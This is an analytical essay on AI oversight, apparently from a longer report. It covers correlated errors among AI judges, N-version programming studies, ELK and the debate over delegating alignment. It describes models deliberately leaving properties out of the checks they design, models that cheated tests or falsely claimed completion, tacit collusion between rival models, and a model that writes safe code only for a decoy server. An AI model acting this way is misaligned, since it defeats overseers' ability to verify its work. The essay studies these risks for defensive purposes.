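Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that does not require a stronger judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in its instructions, then compare how likely it is to give the same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In their four main runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. With the weaker grader, it stopped improving at around the same time as the panel's scores, while the grader's scores kept rising.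 But it measures only how well the model has learned to follow the rubric, so it cannot reveal a property that the rubric leaves out.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write tag comparisons like the one in Keyczar and rewards programs that give the right answer quickly. Programs that stop at the first mismatch are faster, so they earn more reward, but their running time leaks the secret. If the auditors don't know about timing attacks either, their audits will seem to confirm that training is working, even as the model comes to write the leak into nearly every program.

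## Errors shared by the designer of a check and the system it checks

A developer might try to catch the timing leak by having a second model design the check. This works if the check covers timing even though the first model overlooked it. If both models overlook timing, the check will miss the leak. (Deliberately leaving a property out of the check is a separate problem.) The risk depends on how often each model misses a property and how often they miss the same ones.

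### The chance that both miss it

Suppose the model that writes the program and the model that designs the check each miss a relevant property with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. Then

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the probability that both models miss the property if their misses are independent, and the second is the covariance of the misses. With p = 0.2, both models miss the property 4% of the time if r = 0 and 12% if r = 0.5. At r = 1 they miss the same properties, so the figure is 20%, the same as with one model.

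Correlation does more damage when the models are good:

| Chance that each model misses | Both miss, r = 0 | Both miss, r = 0.5 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.6% | 10.5 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 50 |

For small p, the result is close to r·p. So at r = 0.5, adding a second model reduces the number of missed properties only by about half, no matter how rarely that model misses one.

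### Programs written by people who worked apart

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs from the same specification, and a system runs them all and uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and treating matching outputs as correct. Both methods rely on separately written programs failing on different inputs.

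Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

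Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. A developer who used either program to check the other would probably have seen no disagreement on those 37 inputs.

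Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch one-off mistakes more easily and leave the shared ones. If so, the faults that remain after thorough debugging are the ones a second program is least likely to expose. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already debugged.

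The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers concluded that using several versions may still help, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

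### The same task for coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. In 87 of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

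The most common mistake was again geometric. One condition depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 2 can contain the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 4.25. With a limit of 3, such a program wrongly reports that the points do not fit. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several agent systems.

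Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a group of three failed 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, and the worst group failed 419. But a group of three still fails a test whenever two of its members make the same mistake, and in each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 tests.

### How alike are the errors of language models?

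Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so researchers have to separate shared errors from shared success. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their score is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this score equals r in the formula above. The researchers' own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is.

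Researchers compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the more capable models' mistakes were more alike. Models acting as judges also favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored ten percentage points higher than the smaller Qwen model on a multiple-choice version of the test. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that similarity causes the bias.

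*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a simpler measure. It compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models again had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

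Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in 400 pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With an 8% error rate, that correlation implies a 4.8% chance that two of them err together, over seven times the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers' own count gives a ratio of 7.7. The correlation among leading models barely changed after adjusting for how difficult smaller models found each pair.

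These studies all measure wrong choices between given answers. Omitting a property is a different kind of mistake, because the designer has to think of the property itself. A model that would pick "leaks timing" from four options might not think of timing when writing a list, while another model might think of it. The measured correlations are therefore only a rough guide to r for omissions, which could be higher or lower.

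### Choosing a different model

Evidence is mixed on whether using a model from another family reduces shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a panel of 21 model judges for product data, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found no such benefit among leading models, where the correlation was 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

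Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), with a correlation of only 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, though, so the two miss rates differ and the formula becomes

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In this experiment the leading models were wrong 11% of the time on average and the small ones 34%. Two leading models from different providers would therefore both be wrong about 5.3% of the time, and a leading model and a small one about 4.8%. A small model is thus as useful a second opinion as another leading one, provided that somebody can tell which judge is right when the two disagree. A leading model and a small one also disagree much more often than two leading models do. Majority voting provides no way to tell which judge is right, and Hossain and colleagues' results for it were mixed.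 A panel of six leading and five small models beat the GPT, Claude and Grok panel on one dataset (71.3% against 68.0%) and lost to it on the other (91.5% against 93.3%).

Disagreement between models can also warn that an answer may be wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model to measure how improbable the words of the first model's answer are. The signal's score is the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more improbable than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the signal scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Same-sized second models from different families did as well on MMLU as much stronger ones.

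That did not hold on TriviaQA, where models have to produce answers to factual questions themselves. The signal averaged 0.78 when the second model was much more accurate than the first and 0.59 when their accuracy was close. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, the score was 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share. Writing a list of properties resembles TriviaQA more than MMLU, since nobody supplies the options.

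Even the MMLU result gives a weak judge only limited reassurance, because in every pair the checking model was at least as accurate as the model it checked. In one of the best same-sized pairs, Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B with a score of 0.90, but Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo 56%. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters.

### Changing what the designer knows

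Rewording the instructions does little to diversify a panel's errors. Hossain and colleagues used two prompt styles, and on their main dataset, judges with different styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. Providing new information is more promising. RubricRAG's rubrics came closer to the physicians' when the model saw expert rubrics for similar questions. Similarly, a developer could give the check's designer the public record of the vLLM flaw, which describes the timing attack, so that the designer doesn't have to think of timing unprompted. But someone has to find the right record, and unreported flaws have no public record.

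A developer can also separate the roles of producer and judge. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a system in which each judge sees only a piece of work and the part of the specification it should satisfy, not the record of how the producer arrived at it. This prevents the producer's reasoning from swaying the judge, but it doesn't help when both lack the same knowledge. The paper's pilot of 47 runs doesn't test the idea, because it left out most of these restrictions and used the same model as producer and judge.

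Even people who work separately can share a source of error. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project whose programmers worked from specifications in three languages. One person had written all three, so they differed only in form, and anything that person overlooked could be missing from all of them.

Criteria supplied by people are a further source of diversity. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel of k is worth as

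k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their r was 0.39, and the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The figure for human annotators was 5.8, but the majority of such annotators also defined the right answers, which may favour them.

A weak judge cannot supply "takes constant time" as a starting criterion, but may be able to supply a broader one, such as "an attacker learns nothing useful from anything the server does". A model that had not thought of timing might think of it when working through what an attacker can observe. CheckEval, which starts from general criteria that people chose, had the best recall in RubricBench but still missed nearly half of the human criteria, so a model given general criteria may still miss specific ones.

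The judge should consider every property the models suggest, even though rejecting the irrelevant ones takes extra work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A judge who kept only the properties that most models suggested would discard a warning about timing that came from only one model.

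### What agreement shows when everyone misses the same thing

A unanimous verdict is weaker evidence when the judges share errors. Kohli's nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 290 of those verdicts (90.9%) were right. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous verdicts. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 items, including some where their wrong verdicts differed. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

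More reviewers cannot remove a blind spot that all of them share. Suppose a fraction b of relevant properties lies in the blind spot, and each reviewer independently misses any other property with probability m. The chance that n reviewers all miss a property is

b + (1 − b)mⁿ,

which never falls below b. If b = 1/9 and m = 0.1, each reviewer misses 20% of properties and any two have a correlation of 0.5, as in the first example:

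| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 11.1% |

Reviewers after the second add almost nothing. The correlation between pairs is not enough to determine the size of the blind spot. If some properties were harder to notice than others but none were impossible to notice, more reviewers would keep helping, even with the same p and r. Hossain and colleagues likewise find that the pattern of shared errors matters as well as their average correlation.

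When ten reviewers share a blind spot, their approval doesn't change the probability of a flaw inside it, because they would all approve the output with or without the flaw. If 30% of tag comparisons leak their secret through timing and no reviewer knows about timing leaks, then 30% of the comparisons that all ten approve may still leak it.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. These examples reveal only mistakes that their labellers could recognise, a limit that also applies to RubricBench's annotators.

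## Whether an untrusted model can be relied on to design its own oversight

Reviewers can all overlook the same property without any bad intent. But a model that designs a check may also deliberately leave out a property, for example to get a program that lacks it accepted. The judge sees the same incomplete list of properties to check in both cases. If the judge asks the model whether the list is complete, the judge must then assess whether the answer is true.

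### The circularity

The difficulty can take the form of an argument:

1. The judge cannot tell whether a list of properties has coverage.
2. A strong model states that the list has coverage.
3. This statement is itself an output, so the judge needs a reason to believe it before relying on it.
4. The only way to get such a reason is to work out whether the list has coverage.

The judge therefore has no reason to rely on the statement. A second model's assurance about the first would not help, because the same argument applies to the second model.

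*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a larger version of this problem. In some AI safety plans, each generation of AI agents helps gather the evidence that the next generation is safe. Suppose there are ten handovers between generations, and each has a 95% chance of being sound if the earlier ones were. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If one fails, an unsafe agent may be producing the safety evidence from then on.

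Avoiding the conclusion requires weakening a premise. For some tasks people can establish coverage, as they did for the greatest common divisor by proving that the verifier accepts no wrong answer. On most tasks the judge can only refute coverage, by finding a bad output that passes. It therefore makes sense to ask models what the checks miss instead of asking for assurance that they are complete, because a test can confirm a specific omission, such as "the running time depends on the tag", but not that nothing is missing. This helps only if some model names the omission.

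The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Patients trust surgeons whose technique they cannot assess because earlier patients recovered and other surgeons would notice malpractice. A judge might find similar indirect reasons to believe a model. But these reasons are weak if the model behaves well only when the judge can find out the truth.

### Leaving out a property on purpose

Suppose a model has learned about timing attacks and has written a tag comparison that is vulnerable to them, like the one in Keyczar. If the judge asks it to design the check, it can propose ten relevant properties that its program has and omit the requirement that the comparison run in constant time. All ten would pass an audit because they are sound, and a critic looking for false statements would find none.

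The judge can at least ask the model, "Do you know of a relevant property that this list omits?" If the model does know of one, answering "no" would be a lie. The judge can't detect the lie at the time, but if someone later finds a timing leak and the model's other answers show that it knew about timing attacks, the judge has evidence that the model lied.

Models already make false statements about their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could easily identify the false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible.

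Training can also produce convenient omissions that no model planned. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that rewarding strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards those that fool the reviewer. Suppose 10% of a model's lists have a gap that reviewers notice and 2% have a gap that they miss. Training on the reviewers' verdicts may remove only the first kind, so reviewers who caught five in six gaps before training would catch none of those that remain. Bowkis and colleagues expect this in AI-generated research even if the agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

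### What the model knows and what the judge would believe

Developers might train a model to report omissions it knows about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is hard, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people like.

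Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake while the footage still looks perfect. If a predictor gets the footage right because it has worked out that there will be a fake, it seems, in some sense, to know about the fake, and the problem is to extract that knowledge.

Developers could add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. They would train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The *human simulator*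 works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?":

| Predicted footage | Predicted reality | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond on the pedestal | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| Empty pedestal | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| Diamond on the pedestal | A fake has replaced the diamond | No | Yes |

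If the training examples are all like the first two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly and get the same reward, so training does not favor the honest one. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If people mislabel ten of 1,000 examples, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 990.

The same can happen when a judge asks, "Does this list leave out anything that matters?" A model that reports what it knows would mention running time, but one that predicts what the judge would find convincing would answer "no", because the judge has never heard of timing attacks. The two models would give the same answers on practice lists whose gaps the judge can recognise.

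Having someone who knows the truth label harder examples would catch some reporters that imitate humans, but not all. For example, a human operator could tamper with the vault's camera in a way that other people would miss, then record what really happened. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws that a person could think of exploiting. The operator uses number 9, while an observer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer in training, but one that imitates a person who checks all hundred gives the right one. The second reporter would still fail to report an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

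AI assistants could teach the operator more, which would widen the range of examples, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training a model to predict something may take far less computation than training one to explain it. A future system might predict how proteins fold long before any system trained with a similar amount of computation could explain the folding to people. The predictor would then still use information that the operator lacks.

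Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, which would not require better labels. This would disfavor the human simulator, which gives the same answer whether the diamond is real or fake. But a reporter could also earn the reward by making its answers partly random.

These counterexamples show possible outcomes, not necessarily typical ones, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case. They say it is not obvious which reporter would result from training, and they think translating the predictor's understanding directly may be the most natural way to answer. They search for strategies with no counterexample, so a strategy they reject might still work in practice.

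A question about missing properties is also harder than the questions they study, which have clear answers. For example, Lawson and Yardley both knew that the repaired code leaked the tag's length but disagreed about whether it mattered. Even a perfectly honest model also cannot report a property it doesn't know about.

### The dispute over delegation

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) argues that the main obstacle to delegation is the delegator's ignorance. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert cannot convince her that this is impossible. A less scrupulous expert would give her something that looks right and hide the problems.

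Wentworth gives an example that involves no deception. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A researcher inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. The researcher's boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer. The boss is right that there is no deception, but neither of them thinks to ask whether the answer is the model's best estimate of anything. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this.

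He adds that people need some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fool, so they may reward the wrong behaviour in a model. He also says that someone who doesn't notice a failure cannot correct it by trying again.

The main reply is that delegation requires only a reliable way to verify the result. President Kennedy could have offered a reward for landing astronauts on the Moon without knowing how to design a rocket, because anyone could see whether they had landed and come back. A review that appears with Wentworth's post argues more generally that if checking ideas were not easier than inventing them, open debate would be useless, and even someone who had solved AI safety could not convince anyone else. The reviewer doubts that the world is like that, but thinks delegation would need strong safeguards and a very cautious developer.

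The counterargument is that people without the expertise cannot tell whether they are verifying the right thing. The client in the sketch could have someone else design a test of the expert's drawing, then check only the design herself. She would still have to judge a claim about lines and colours, so she would do better to try drawing the lines. Wentworth similarly advises people to learn more about the subject themselves, because even incomplete knowledge makes them more likely to notice a mistake.

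I think each side is right about a different kind of task. People can tell whether a Moon landing succeeded from the landing itself. But if we had rewarded code for accepting the right tag and rejecting every other string, we would have rewarded the faulty line in Keyczar, which does both. The argument from open debate shows that people can often recognise a good point once somebody has made it, but not that somebody will make it in time.

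*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* recommends starting with the easier task of automating research that experiments and formal methods can evaluate, then using the results to help automate conceptual research, which is harder. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that many industries have a reason to solve these evaluation problems, which also slow automation outside AI safety. It warns that solutions from other fields might arrive too late for AI safety work, where mistakes may also do more harm.

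### A test with unpublished research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide a small piece of current evidence. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

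The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but designed inadequate checks for them and abandoned them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.

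One agent had to find a way for a model that analyses tables to detect when new data differ from its training data. It tried six hand-designed statistics based on signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper had already objected that six failures did not rule out other signals. The AI reviews named many of the flaws that the human experts considered most serious, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents gave serious and minor criticisms similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats.

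One external reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave too much weight to its verdict. This is a failure to judge relevance, and a weak judge with the same reviews might have made the same mistake. The AI reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot establish this reviewer's accuracy, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record.

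The researchers found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the results contradicted them, so their faults seem to have been honest mistakes. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred approach and knew that an AI had written the work. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The researchers plan larger tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

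Agents do better when someone has already defined success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had agents work on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception. According to Anthropic's page on the study, such faults are a natural test case because many have public benchmarks. The study warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the agents' methods may have harmed abilities nobody measured.

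Human verification is not always reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues recall that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The original authors judged far better than such committees, but a judge who doesn't know what to check has nobody like them to ask.

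### Rival proposers

Competition is one way to start building trust. The judge asks several models to list properties to check and rewards any model that names a relevant property missing from the others' lists. A model that conceals the timing leak then gives its rivals a chance to earn the reward.

The reward also encourages models to suggest trivial properties, so the judge might charge for rejected ones. If an accepted property earns 1 and a rejected one costs c, a proposal with probability p of acceptance is worth making when

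p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of c = 0.25, models should propose only properties that have more than a 20% chance of acceptance. This discourages padding, but also discourages a model from mentioning a real danger that the judge would probably not understand. A low penalty and a chance to explain the danger would help.

The method assumes that at least one rival can identify the property, that the judge can recognise its relevance, and that the reward for reporting the property exceeds whatever the rival would gain by withholding it. The first assumption can fail even among honest models, because correlated errors can cause them all to miss the same property.

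If the models can tell when the answer is known, they may compete on those tasks and stay silent on the rest. They would not need to communicate, because two copies of the same model, given similar information, may each conclude that the other will keep quiet. Using models from different developers makes this less likely, though it may not reduce the errors they share.

### Planted omissions

The judge can also test the whole procedure by planting an omission. Security specialists take a sound list for the tag comparison, delete the timing requirement and give the list to programmers who have never heard of timing attacks. If the programmers approve the list, using whatever AI help they would normally have, the procedure has failed on a case where the specialists know the list is incomplete.

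A more demanding version trains a model to defeat the procedure. Let R_oversight be the score that the procedure gives a list and R_true the score from the specialists. The attacking model receives

R = αR_oversight − (1 − α)R_true,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much it matters to look good. With α = 0.5, a list that scores 0.9 on both earns nothing, while a list that scores 0.9 with the procedure and 0.2 with the specialists earns 0.35. The testers then look for the worst list that still gets a normal score from the procedure. If even a model trained in this way cannot get a bad list approved, that is much better evidence than a good score on ordinary lists.

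When no specialist knows the truth, testers can train two models to win approval for contradictory answers. If both succeed, the procedure has approved at least one wrong answer. If they fail, the procedure may still be consistently wrong, for example if every judge wrongly believes that timing never matters.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* reports a similar experiment with a word-guessing game. The researchers simulated overseers with various flaws and found that oversight techniques could fully compensate for them, though this took more computation. But the researchers had built in the flaws themselves, and each technique covered a different set of them. A judge who doesn't know his own blind spot would not know which technique to choose.

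Testing a model with planted omissions relies on the deleted properties being similar to the ones the model would really leave out. Testers can delete only properties they know about, so a model may be able to recognise a planted omission and report it while keeping quiet about one of its own. The human operator in the vault has the same difficulty.

The test can work even if the trained attacker knows about it, because the attacker is rewarded for behaving as badly as it can. The attacker could still hold back so that the testers overrate their procedure and leave its weaknesses unfixed. Advocates of the method expect training to overcome this in most important settings, but not when the attacker must happen upon a very rare behaviour to earn any reward.

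### Track records

A judge could also rely on a model that has reported every gap on many tasks with known answers. If the model is honest, the 3/n limit used for checking code also applies to how often it misses a gap. But that limit holds only for tasks like those in its record, and the judge wants help with harder ones.

A clean record can also be worthless as evidence of honesty. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is strategic, meaning that it omits a property whenever it believes nobody knows the answer. Assume also that an honest model would report every gap in these tests. If the strategic model always recognises a test, 300 clean results leave the 5% unchanged, because both kinds of model would produce them. If it has a 2% chance of mistaking each test for a real task, its chance of passing all 300 is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%, and a clean record lowers the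 judge's estimate from 5% to about 0.01%.

A few convincing tests are therefore more useful than many obvious ones. Unpublished results are a good source of convincing tests because the answer exists but no model can have read it. A newly found security flaw could also be used before its discoverer publishes it.

But convincing tests are getting harder to make. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think it is increasingly infeasible to hide one from capable models. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model taking it that it is a test. They add that models can pick up much subtler clues that a human reviewer would not think to check, including signs of who wrote a text.

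### Real-world outcomes

Outcomes can reveal a missing property that nobody had thought of. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show that a field can recover from a shared mistake if its ideas are easy to test. They consider such correction less effective in fields with weaker tests, such as psychology.

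Learning from real outcomes can mean letting harmful ones happen. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a drug to patients shows whether it works but could kill someone, while testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect on people. A developer who trains a model to make money can move gradually from imaginary trades to real ones. The note suggests that there may be no such gradual path for testing whether a very powerful AI is safe, because the direct test is to release it.

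As an inexpensive compromise, the owner can run the tag comparison code on a server that guards nothing valuable and pay people to break in. This assumes that a failure would be noticed during the trial and that someone could trace it to its cause. The server accepts a forged message with a correct tag as genuine, so the owner might notice only the thousands of failed attempts before it.

A trial on a decoy server also has to use the same code that will later guard real secrets. If the owner asks the model for a new version after the trial, a model that can tell the two servers apart could write safe code for the decoy and leave the leak in the code for the real server.
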